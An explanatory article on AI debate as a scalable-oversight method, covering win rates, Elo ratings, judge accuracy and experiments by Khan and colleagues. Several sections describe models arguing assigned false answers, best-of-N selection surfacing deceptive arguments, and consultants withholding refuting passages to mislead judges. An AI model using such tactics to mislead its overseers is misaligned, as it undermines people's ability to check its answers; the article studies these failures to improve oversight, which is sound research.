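# Debate Wins as Evidence: Do They Show That a Model Is Right or That It Is Persuasive?

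## What happens in a debate between models, and what can a win show?

In research on artificial intelligence, a debate is a protocol in which two language models (programs trained to produce text) argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the exchange and picks one answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems whose answers they cannot check themselves, a problem called scalable oversight. Researchers also count each debater's wins and use the counts to measure the models or the method. What the counts measure is open to dispute, because a judge who cannot check the facts may pick an answer because it is true, because the more capable model defended it, or because the argument for it was well made.

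### An invented debate

Suppose a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words is about Ilse, who runs a landing beacon on an icy moon. One night she switches the beacon off while a supply ship is on its way, and the question is why. Answer A, which is correct, is that she wants to keep the ship from landing on melting ice. Answer B is that she wants to hide an ore deposit from her employer.

Two models, X and Y, receive the full story, the question and both answers. The experimenters assign answer A to X and answer B to Y, without telling either model which answer is right. The judge receives the question and the answers but not the story. X opens by quoting the line "The pad had gone soft as bread," and explains that a heavy ship would break through. Y opens with a line from an earlier scene, "Nobody at the company needs to hear about the ridge," and adds that Ilse had found ore there. Software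 confirms that both lines appear word for word in the story. In the second round, X quotes a passage in which Ilse reports the ore by radio, hours before she touches the beacon. Y insists that ships had landed on soft ice before, but quotes nothing. The judge picks answer A.

The experimenters record the transcript, the side each model defended, the judge's pick and, in some studies, the judge's confidence. They then compare the pick with the ground truth, the correct answer that they have hidden from the judge. Each verdict counts toward two measures, which are calculated over many debates. A model's win rate is the share of its debates that it wins, and researchers can use win rates to fit Elo ratings like those used in chess. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer.

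### Debate, consultancy and the unaided judge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates much like this one. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, so neither could answer the other's latest argument until the next round. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave the judge a larger role. Their judges, all human, could question both sides, gave a probability for each answer on every turn, and decided when to stop. Each extra round slightly reduced their score.

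Judge accuracy means little without a baseline. The simplest is an unaided judge, who sees the question and the two answers and must choose without reading any arguments. Khan and colleagues call this a "naive judge". In Ilse's case, such a judge has only the wording of the answers to go on.

Michael and colleagues introduced a closer comparison called consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question it before accepting or rejecting that answer. The consultant is equally likely to be assigned the correct or the incorrect answer, so the judge starts with the same odds as in a debate. In Ilse's case, the judge might therefore hear only from Y, which has a genuine line about the ridge, with nobody to bring up the radio report. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training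 method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this method teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

Both baselines are easier to beat than they look. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that an unaided judge has less information than the judge of a debate, so an improvement may come from the quotations alone. It also argues that beating consultancy shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That is worth establishing, but it does not show that debate is the best available protocol.

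### Stories that the judge cannot read

A judge who knew as much as the debaters could ignore them. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues prevented this through information asymmetry, a design in which the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues had suggested using this gap in knowledge to stand in for the gap in reasoning ability between future systems and their supervisors. The stand-in is imperfect, since lacking a document is different from being unable to follow the reasoning. The alternative is to use a weaker model as judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that this may capture other aspects of the gap in ability, but that a weak judge may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts become very noisy. Hiding information does not weaken the judge's reasoning in this way.

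Both teams took their stories from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Hired writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four answer options. Three or five other readers then answered with no time limit, marked whether each question had a single best answer, and named the most tempting wrong option, the "best distractor". Five more readers had only 45 seconds per question, and a question entered the hard subset if most of them got it wrong. For the debates, the experimenters kept only the correct option and the best distractor. They used only old science-fiction stories, so that a judge could not answer from general knowledge.

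Ground truth in these experiments is therefore agreement among people who read the whole story. Khan and colleagues applied a stricter standard, keeping only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. This filter makes the answer key dependable, but it also selects unusual questions, which seem hard to someone who hasn't read the story but have a settled answer for anyone who has. Many of the questions people would like to ask a capable model are not like that.

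The quotations are the only part of the story the judge sees directly. In Khan and colleagues' version, software marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the text, and the judge has instructions to trust only verified quotations. They acknowledge that without this check, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer was right. A debater can still mislead the judge with real lines. Y's quotation about the ridge, for example, is authentic but supports the wrong answer.

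### The hypothesis that lies are easier to refute than to tell

The case for reading wins as evidence of truth goes back to a claim by Irving and colleagues that in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regarded whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question. Their game is zero-sum (one debater gains exactly what the other loses), so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. If the claim holds, a debater who lies to an equally able opponent will usually lose. Training models to win would then teach them to be honest, and a judge could treat a win as a sign that the answer had survived a serious attempt to refute it.

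A counting problem, adapted here from their paper, shows how a judge could reach a correct verdict without being able to find the answer alone. Suppose a debater claims there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Her opponent makes her say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers must be wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong figure. She has to divide that half in the same way, and each division narrows the range that contains an error. After about ten divisions, the two disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that her figures add up at each step and whether that last number is prime.

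*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes one difficulty for debate, the obfuscated argument, which is dishonest and has a flaw that the opponent can only guess at. Irving and colleagues listed others. The debaters must be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger one may tell lies that the other cannot refute. People also tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which could protect a popular falsehood from any rebuttal. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, add that the kind of question matters. The accurate answer is also the most convincing one when the dispute is over the solution to a set of equations, but a compelling lie may win when it is over which restaurant to visit.

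The later experiments also assigned the debaters' answers, which affects what a win means. In the 2018 proposal the debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so neither has to lie. In the *QuALITY* debates one side must always defend a falsehood. This suits a test of the hypothesis that honesty is the best strategy, which holds if the honest player beats any liar. Irving and colleagues assigned the roles of honest player and liar in their own first experiment for the same reason. But if Y had won the debate about the beacon, nobody could have inferred that Y had misread the story or was inclined to deceive, because the experimenters had told it which answer to defend.

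### Three conclusions that people draw from wins

People take debate wins to show that the winning answer is true, that the winning model is capable, or that the protocol favours truth. Each of these claims needs evidence beyond a single verdict, even when one win seems to support all three.

In an experiment, the researchers have an answer key, so they don't need a debate win to know whether answer A is true. Where no key exists, the strength of a win as evidence for answer A depends on the judge's past record. Suppose the same judge, reading debates between similar models, had picked the true answer in 80 of 100 earlier cases (a made-up figure). If nothing beforehand favoured either answer, a win would make answer A about 80 percent likely to be true. This estimate applies only to questions that resemble the earlier ones, so a good record on short stories with verified quotations is weak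 support for a verdict on economic policy.

X may have won because it had the correct side, and so better evidence from the story, rather than because it is the more capable model. To check, the experimenters would have to swap the sides and repeat the debate over many questions and opponents. If X kept winning from both sides, they could call it the more persuasive model, meaning that it is better at moving a judge or listener towards an assigned position, whether or not that position is true. Khan and colleagues measure persuasiveness by the judge's approval, which doesn't require an answer key. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the same Elo ratings as a measure of the debaters' capabilities, and mention that Khan and colleagues call it persuasiveness. The two overlap, since X had to understand the story to find the radio report. But if X wins through a confident tone or a style that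 this judge happens to like, it is persuasive without necessarily being more capable.

Whether the broader word is justified is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to assess traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) analyses a test of language models as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon, and researchers then base a claim on them. For instance, a set of school mathematics problems is a task that stands for multi-step reasoning, and the metric is the share of exactly correct answers. In debate, the task is to defend assigned answers and the metric is the judge's choice, but the phenomenon they stand for is in dispute.

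Bean and colleagues advise test designers to measure only the intended phenomenon. A debate can easily fail that standard. X might lose because it formats its quotations wrongly or refuses to defend an answer that the story contradicts, and neither failure would mean that it had read the story badly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report test results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. Treating X's debate record this way would need independent support, such as agreement between that record and X's scores on other tests of reading and reasoning.

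The claim that the protocol favours truth is about the rules of the debate, regardless of who is debating. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play by both debaters always leads to an accurate answer. One debate between two imperfect models cannot establish that. A more practical test is to ask how often X would have won if it had defended answer B. If the judge would have sided with X just as often, the protocol rewards X's skill and gives X no incentive to argue for the truth.

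High judge accuracy does not show that a protocol rewards truth either. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which a model chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. If the model is mostly truthful, the judge will mostly be right, but a lie would have earned the same reward. They therefore compare the score a model receives for arguing the true answer with its score for arguing the false one. In a debate between two copies of one model that write simultaneously, this comparison is equivalent to judge accuracy, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy is under study. Khan and colleagues found that debaters on *QuALITY* questions did better when arguing the correct side, but an advantage measured with particular models and judges does not guarantee the same advantage under optimal play.

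## How are win rates, Elo ratings and judge accuracy calculated, and how do they differ?

Researchers calculate several numbers from debate verdicts, including the advantage of arguing the correct side. Two debaters can have the same win rate and Elo rating even if the judge picks the correct answer much more often in one debater's debates than in the other's.

### From verdicts to a win rate

Suppose X and Y, the two models that argued about Ilse's beacon, debate 100 questions of the same kind. (All results for X and Y here are invented.) On each question, the experimenters assign one answer to X and the other to Y. The judge picks X's answer 90 times, so X has a win rate of 90 percent. But X may have had the easier answers to defend, so the experimenters run all 100 debates again with the answers swapped. This time X wins 50. Its average win rate over both runs is 70 percent.

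Khan and colleagues calculate win rates this way, and call X more persuasive than Y if X's average is above 50 percent. After the swap, each debater has defended both answers to every question, so it has argued for the correct answer exactly half the time, even if nobody knows which answer is correct.

Judge models can favour an answer because of its position on the page, so the judge also reads each transcript twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time.

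Win rates also have sampling error. If a model wins 70 percent of 200 debates, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 76 percent.

### From win rates to Elo ratings

A win rate depends on the opponent. Winning 70 percent against Y may be less impressive than winning 60 percent against a stronger model. Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess in 1959, put all the debaters on one scale. If d is X's rating minus Y's, the formula is:

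X's expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give 50 percent. A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent, 200 points gives 76 percent, and 400 points gives 91 percent. To go from a win rate w to a rating difference, the formula becomes:

d = 400 × log10(w / (1 − w))

X's 70 percent win rate therefore puts it 147 Elo points above Y. Because of the sampling error, the true lead could be anywhere from about 100 to 200 points.

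Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Leaderboards of language models commonly centre the scale on 1,500, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does, while Khan and colleagues set one of their models to zero. A rating of 1,650 on the first scale and one of 150 on the second could both represent a 150-point lead, but the first lead is over an average opponent and the second is over the reference model, so the two ratings are not comparable.

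With more than two debaters, there is usually no set of ratings that reproduces every win rate exactly. Khan and colleagues choose the ratings that minimise the squared differences between predicted and observed win rates. They estimate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which here means refitting the ratings to 1,000 random resamples of the results.

The experimenters also have to decide who debates whom. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used a full round robin, in which every debater meets every other and argues both sides. This requires many more debates as the number of debaters grows, since 20 of them make 190 pairings. Khan and colleagues needed only 40 pairings because they ran a Swiss-style tournament, a format used in chess. The organisers list the debaters by expected strength and pair neighbours on the list. The winner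 of each pairing gets a point. The organisers then re-sort the list by points and pair neighbours again, skipping any two that have already met.

Pairing debaters of similar strength also makes the ratings more precise. A change in win rate from 50 to 52 percent corresponds to 14 Elo points, but a change from 95 to 97 percent corresponds to 92, so a small error in the win rate of a lopsided match can distort a rating badly.

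### What Elo ratings assume

An Elo rating is a single number, so it can only describe transitive results. If debater A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A must beat C by an even wider margin. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out that rock, paper and scissors would all receive the same rating, although the outcome of each pairing is certain. They also give a real example from the board game Go, involving two versions of the program AlphaGo and another program, Zen. The first version beat the second in 70 percent of games, the second beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60 percent. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

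In debate, the judge could produce such cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for them in a simpler task, where a model judge compares two replies to an ordinary instruction. Across several groups of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences within a group were inconsistent on 4 to 8 percent of instructions. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, the figure was 21 to 23 percent. But when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. Similarly, in debates, Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, report a single violation of transitivity among 55 pairings. Transitivity therefore seems a fair approximation for averages over many questions, even though it sometimes fails on individual ones.

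Ratings also depend on the pool of debaters. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three players. The strongest beats the middle one 55 percent of the time and the weakest 90 percent, while the middle one beats the weakest 52 percent of the time. If the pool contains ten copies of the middle player, the fitted ratings imply that the strongest beats the weakest 63 percent of the time rather than 90, because the many close results against the copies outweigh the one lopsided result. Debate studies often have near-copies in the pool. Khan and colleagues' 20 debaters, for instance, were variants of only four models.

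Finally, a rating measures a debater's success with a particular judge. Khan and colleagues got different ratings when they changed the judge, so ratings from studies with different judges are not comparable, even if the debaters are the same.

It is less clear how much these assumptions matter in practice. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the model behind Elo ratings on eight sets of results, from chess and tennis to people's votes on language models, and rejected it for all eight. Yet Elo ratings often predicted results better than more complex systems, especially where each player had few games, because a system with more numbers to estimate needs more data. But Tang and colleagues warn that the choice of pairings can distort an Elo ranking even when the results are transitive. This is a reason for some caution about Swiss-style tournaments, which base pairings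 on earlier results.

### Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill

Many leaderboards that report "Elo" ratings in fact fit a Bradley–Terry model. It uses the same formula to turn a rating difference into a win rate, but estimates the ratings differently. In chess, a player's rating changes after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant such as 16 or 32. With K at 32, a player rated 200 points above the opponent gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a loss. Recent games count for more, which makes sense for people because their strength changes.

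A model with fixed weights does not improve between games. Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies, therefore switched to a Bradley–Terry fit in December 2023. This method ignores the order of the games and finds the ratings that make all the results most probable. Arena reported more stable ratings and better confidence intervals. Khan and colleagues also fit their ratings to all the results at once, but they minimise squared error instead of maximising probability.

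TrueSkill adds a measure of uncertainty by keeping two numbers for each player, an estimate of skill and a standard deviation. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's *TrueSkill* describes how Microsoft used the system to match players on its Xbox gaming service. Newcomers have an estimate of 25 and a standard deviation of about 8.3. The displayed score is the estimate minus three standard deviations, so newcomers start at about zero and need consistent results to climb. TrueSkill also allows for draws and replaces Elo's logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution.

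Tracking uncertainty is useful when some debaters have met few opponents, and Cao and Zhao chose TrueSkill for their debate benchmark because it handles incomplete results well. Khan and colleagues calculated both kinds of rating and got the same ranking. The choice between these methods therefore matters less than the fact that none of them uses the answer key. They can show that X wins more often than Y, but not whether X has to be arguing for the correct answer to do so.

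### Win rate is a sum, judge accuracy a difference

Suppose the experimenters had arranged the two runs so that X defended the correct answer in every debate of the first run and the incorrect answer in every debate of the second. X then won 90 percent of its debates on the correct side (call this c) and 50 percent on the incorrect side (call this i). Its overall win rate is the average:

win rate = (c + i) / 2

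When X has the correct side, the judge is right whenever X wins, which has probability c. When X has the incorrect side, the judge is right whenever X loses, which has probability 1 − i. The judge's accuracy over both runs is the average of these:

judge accuracy = (c + 1 − i) / 2 = 1/2 + (c − i) / 2

X's truth advantage is c − i, and judge accuracy is one half plus half of that advantage. Win rate depends on the sum of c and i, while judge accuracy depends on their difference, so you can't calculate one from the other.

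Suppose another model, Z, also debates Y on these questions. Z wins 75 percent of the time on the correct side and 65 percent on the incorrect side.

| Measure | X against Y | Z against Y |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on the correct side (c) | 90% | 75% |
| Win rate on the incorrect side (i) | 50% | 65% |
| Overall win rate | 70% | 70% |
| Elo lead over Y | 147 points | 147 points |
| Truth advantage | 40 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
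| Judge accuracy | 70% | 55% |

The judge picks the true answer in 70 percent of X's debates but in only 55 percent of Z's, which is little better than chance. Without an answer key, X and Z would look equally good.

Any two opponents have the same truth advantage in their debates with each other. Against X, Y wins 50 percent of the time on the correct side and 10 percent on the incorrect side, a difference of 40 percentage points, the same as X's. This advantage may be due as much to Y's poor defence of false answers as to anything X does.

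### What a win implies about the answer

The same two rates determine how strongly a win suggests that an answer is true when there is no key to consult. If both answers were equally likely to be true before the debate, Bayes' rule gives:

chance that X's answer is true after X wins = c / (c + i)

If X wins, the chance that its answer is true is 0.90 / 1.40, or 64 percent. If X loses, the chance that its answer is false is (1 − i) / ((1 − c) + (1 − i)), which is 0.50 / 0.60, or 83 percent. For Z the figures are only 54 and 58 percent.

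A win by Y, the weaker debater, is therefore stronger evidence that the winning answer is true than a win by X, because X often wins with a false answer but seldom loses with a true one. Y is five times as likely to win with a true answer as with a false one, while X is only 1.8 times as likely. The judge accuracy of 70 percent does not show this difference because it averages the accuracy when X wins (64 percent) and when Y wins (83 percent), weighted by how often each debater wins.

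The result changes if the two answers were not equally likely to be true before the debate. If X's answer had only a 25 percent chance of being true, a win for X would raise that chance to 37.5 percent, so the judge's verdict would still probably be wrong.

### Why researchers measure judge accuracy in self-play

A mismatch between the debaters limits how accurate the judge can be. If one debater won every debate, including the half in which it defended the false answer, the judge would be right exactly half the time.

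A less extreme mismatch sets a higher limit. When a debater's win rate w is above one half, the truth advantage is greatest if the debater wins every debate on the correct side. Then c is 1, i is 2w − 1, and judge accuracy is 1/2 + (1 − w). When w is below one half, the best case for the judge is that the debater loses every debate on the incorrect side. Then i is 0, c is 2w, and judge accuracy is 1/2 + w. One formula covers both cases:

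highest possible judge accuracy = 1/2 + min(w, 1 − w)

At a win rate of 70 percent, judge accuracy can be at most 80 percent, and at a win rate of 90 percent, at most 60 percent. An accuracy of 60 percent could therefore be the best possible result in a lopsided match or a poor one in an even match.

Self-play, in which two copies of one model debate each other, removes this limit. The average win rate is 50 percent by definition, so judge accuracy can reach 100 percent. One copy wins on the correct side exactly when the other loses on the incorrect side, so judge accuracy equals c. Khan and colleagues measure judge accuracy in self-play because it follows the original motivation for debate, and the higher ceiling is another reason to do so. Self-play cannot show which of two models is more persuasive, because every model wins half of its debates against itself. That comparison requires cross-play,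 in which different models debate each other.

High accuracy in self-play can also result from concessions. Khan and colleagues noticed that models often concede when they have to defend a false answer. If a model always did so, c would be 1, i would be 0 and judge accuracy would be 100 percent, but the judge might still be fooled by a model that kept arguing for a false answer. Khan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to improve debaters by raising their Elo ratings, not judge accuracy. A model that concedes half of its debates will get a poor rating in cross-play.

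### Separate ratings for the correct and incorrect sides

With an answer key, researchers can give each debater two Elo ratings, one for arguing the correct side and one for arguing the incorrect side, as Khan and colleagues do. If debater X argues the correct side against debater Y, the Elo formula compares X's correct-side rating with Y's incorrect-side rating. When they switch sides, it compares their other two ratings.

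A single pairing is not enough to work out how far apart X's two ratings are. The results above imply only that the gap between X's ratings and the gap between Y's add up to 382 points. For Z and Y, the two gaps add up to 83 points. Since Y's gap is the same in both cases, X's must be about 298 points wider than Z's, but finding the size of either takes more opponents or a round of self-play.

In self-play both ratings belong to the same model, so judge accuracy a is enough to calculate the gap:

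correct-side rating − incorrect-side rating = 400 × log10(a / (1 − a))

In 2024, Khan and colleagues measured judge accuracy of 76 percent with a model as judge and 88 percent with human judges. By this formula, 76 percent implies a gap of about 200 Elo points and 88 percent a gap of about 346. These gaps are converted from the accuracy figures, not taken from ratings that Khan and colleagues fitted to a tournament.

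Judge accuracy in self-play and the rating gap are therefore two ways of expressing the same result. If a study calculates both from the same debates, they are not separate evidence. Khan and colleagues fitted their ratings to cross-play debates and measured accuracy in self-play on different questions, so the agreement between the two suggests that the gap carries over to new questions and opponents. Only an experiment can show whether the gap is wider for more persuasive debaters, because the sum of c and i can be high whether the difference between them is large or small.

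### Agent score difference and expected agent score

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues extend this distinction to other ways of supervising a model, including those with no opponent. They run each question twice, once with the model (the "agent") arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. In each run they record the probability that the judge gives to the agent's answer. The agent score difference compares the two, using natural logarithms:

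agent score difference = ln(probability when arguing for the true answer) − ln(probability when arguing for the false answer)

In their example, the judge gives the agent's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, so the difference between the natural logarithms is about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because the judge hears different arguments in each run. If the judge had given the false answer a probability of 0.2, the difference would have been 1.39, and the agent would have had a much stronger incentive to tell the truth. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer a version based on squared errors in practice.

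When copies of one model debate simultaneously, both runs share one transcript, so the probabilities add up to 1 and the difference depends only on the judge's probability for the true answer. In consultancy, the difference also depends on how easily the judge believes a lie.

The expected agent score is the counterpart of the win rate. It is the average of the two logarithms, weighted by the agent's chances of arguing for each answer. With equal weights, the example gives an average of ln 0.8 and ln 0.6, which is −0.37 (scores closer to zero are better). Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also consider an agent that responds to incentives, so it argues for the true answer more often when doing so earns a higher score. The larger the parameter β, the weaker this response. At β = 0 the agent always argues for the answer with the higher score, and as β becomes very large it chooses at random. At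 β = 1, the agent in the example would argue for the true answer 57 percent of the time and have an expected score of −0.35.

They describe the expected agent score as a pure measure of capability, and propose comparing it with the agent score difference to predict whether a protocol will still reward honesty as models improve. But the two scores are not independent. In a simultaneous debate between copies of one model with β = 1, if the judge gives the true answer probability p, the agent also argues for the true answer with probability p, so both scores depend only on p. When p is above one half, raising it raises both scores, so a correlation between them in such debates is partly built into the definitions. Equal weights would not solve this problem, because the expected score would then fall as p rose above one half. Measuring persuasiveness separately requires debates between different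 models.

OpenTrust, a protocol imagined by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, shows most clearly why a difference should be measured at all. Under OpenTrust, the judge accepts whichever answer the agent chooses. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chose the correct answer to more than 90 percent of a sample of school mathematics problems. Judge accuracy under OpenTrust would therefore exceed 90 percent, although the judge checks nothing. The judge gives the agent's answer a probability of 1 whether it is true or false, so the agent score difference is ln 1 − ln 1, which is zero.

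The earlier formula for judge accuracy does not apply to OpenTrust, because it assumes that a debater defends each side equally often. If the agent argues for the true answer in a share s of cases, the general formula is:

judge accuracy = s × c + (1 − s) × (1 − i)

Under OpenTrust, c and i are both 1, so judge accuracy equals s and measures only how often the agent chooses to argue for the truth.

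Models that concede are still a problem for the agent score difference. An agent that gives up whenever it has to defend a false answer will have a very large score difference, even if the judge would have believed a more determined liar. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on current models being able to imitate honest and dishonest behaviour reasonably well when asked.

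## Do debaters win more often when they argue the correct answer?

A debater's truth advantage could be positive, zero or negative, and only experiments can show which. Khan and colleagues ran the best-known experiment between November 2023 and January 2024, with models that newer ones have long since surpassed. They found a large advantage for the correct side on questions about short stories. Several explanations fit their data, and these imply different results on other kinds of questions.

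### A tournament between 20 debaters

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models: OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some debaters were just a prompted model. The others also used one or both of two methods that improve arguments without further training.

With best-of-N, the debater writes N versions of each argument, and a preference model keeps the one it rates most convincing. GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model and the tournament judge, and it could not see the story in either role. With critique-and-refinement, a critic that has read the story comments on a draft, and the debater rewrites it. Best-of-N produced the stronger debaters, although the gains stopped at about 16 versions.

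Across the tournament's 291 questions, models had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer than when they argued for the incorrect one. The gap was wider for models with higher overall ratings, which were the ones that won most often.

Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions. Judge accuracy in these debates rose with the debater's overall tournament rating. If this pattern held generally, developers could get more truthful verdicts without an answer key by selecting debaters that win.

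Much of the trend reflects differences between the four underlying models, because the choice of model affected persuasiveness more than either method did. The 20 debaters are therefore not independent pieces of evidence. GPT-4-Turbo's debaters also invented fewer quotations than the weaker models' debaters, which suggests that the rating partly measures care in finding evidence. Still, the trend appeared among the best-of-N versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 alone.

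### Accuracy with model and human judges

To compare debate with its baselines, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 as debater and consultant. The model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo.

| Protocol | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

With the model judge, the truth advantage was 52 percentage points in debate but only 8 in consultancy, where the judge accepted false answers almost as often as true ones.

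A GPT-4-Turbo judge that could read the story was right 92.5 percent of the time. Debate closed about 60 percent of the accuracy gap between a judge with no help and a judge with the full text. On the larger set of 400 questions, every model judge tested was also more accurate with debate than with either baseline.

In the human test, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. In some debates the judges could question the debaters between rounds, but this made no difference to accuracy. Judges were more often right when they were more confident. For the non-interactive debates, Khan and colleagues dropped every verdict given with less than 75 percent confidence. This left 65 percent of the questions, and the judges were right on 94 percent of those. Combining the votes of several judges on the same question raised accuracy to between 95 and 98 percent.

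They also read the transcript of every debate that a human judge got wrong. In 67 percent of these debates, the correct debater had used its evidence poorly, often by not quoting a line from the story that would have settled the question. In 25 percent, the judge had been inattentive. (A mistake could have more than one cause.) So the correct side might often have won with a debater that read the story better.

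### More persuasive consultants misled the judge more often

Consultancy showed the opposite trend. As best-of-N sampling made the consultants more persuasive, those arguing for false answers improved more than those arguing for true ones, and the model judge became less accurate.

Khan and colleagues suggest that selecting among many versions of an argument helped the incorrect side more because reinforcement learning from human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones. On the incorrect side, selection could pick out deceptive arguments that a model would seldom produce on its first attempt.

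In 74 percent of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the false answer. The consultant quoted lines that seemed to support its case and avoided the ones that refuted it. Even a judge who asked good questions could not tell whether a consultant was hiding a passage or no such passage existed. In a debate, the opponent can quote passages that a debater leaves out.

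The same selection method, with the same underlying model, raised judge accuracy in one protocol and lowered it in the other. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence that the winner's answer is correct unless we know whether the winner faced an opponent.

### How the advantage varied with the judge

Khan and colleagues also had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the tournament transcripts that GPT-4-Turbo had judged. With all three judges, the correct side had an advantage and stronger debaters led to higher accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge throughout, and the debaters' win rates differed more when it judged. A GPT-3.5-Turbo debater with best-of-8 won 18 percent of its debates against a GPT-4-Turbo debater with best-of-32 when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 25 percent when Claude 2.1 judged, and 30 percent when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

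The advantage also depended on how well the preference model matched the judge. When the untuned base version of GPT-4 selected the arguments instead, judge accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with the debaters' ratings. Part of the improvement from best-of-N may therefore have come from fitting the arguments to one judge.

Human judges' preferences differed from those of model judges. In a smaller test, human judges evaluated two weaker debaters, one based on Claude 2.1 and one on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo debaters, as the ratings predicted. But they were almost equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, which model judges had rated 139 Elo points apart.

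### Verified quotations did much of the work

The verified quotations may explain the advantage, because debaters can usually find a line that supports the correct answer but must defend an incorrect one with lines that only seem to support it.

Khan and colleagues compared debates in which the debaters could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone, so adding arguments to the quotations helped the wrong side. The researchers kept both in their standard version because people find such debates more natural to read.

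Other results fit this explanation. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. With early prompts, the model judge gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones. After the prompt was rewritten, the label itself affected the judge's decisions. Its accuracy fell when the correct debater's quotations were relabelled as unverified, and rose when the incorrect debater's were.

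Debaters cannot refute a lie until the second round, because they give their opening arguments simultaneously. Yet the model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second. Although the GPT-4-Turbo preference model rated arguments for the false answer as less convincing in later rounds, extra rounds did not raise the judges' accuracy, as they should have if rebuttal were the main source of the truth advantage.

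The advantage is still real, since verified evidence is one way the truth can be easier to defend. But the result is limited to questions on which such evidence exists, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. They expect useful versions of debate to rely on something checkable, such as trusted sources or experimental data. They also note that a stronger model may know things from its training that it cannot easily cite.

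### Models trained to be honest may be poor liars

A different explanation is that developers train chat models to be truthful, so a model may argue weakly for a false answer. Its opponent can then win without better evidence.

This happened to some extent, since debaters sometimes conceded even when the prompt told them not to. Khan and colleagues say it was a bigger problem on other question sets, such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where it is harder to build a persuasive case for a wrong answer. They recommend *QuALITY* partly because its long stories contain plenty of quotations to support either side. They list the models' training as a limitation and say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. They wanted to test models trained only to be helpful, but no developer offered them one, and the base version of GPT-4 could not follow the instructions well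 enough.

However, poor lying is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, methods that improve a model's lies should narrow the truth advantage. Best-of-N had more room to improve the arguments for false answers, because their quality varied more from one version to the next. With best-of-N, the advantage narrowed in consultancy but grew in debate.

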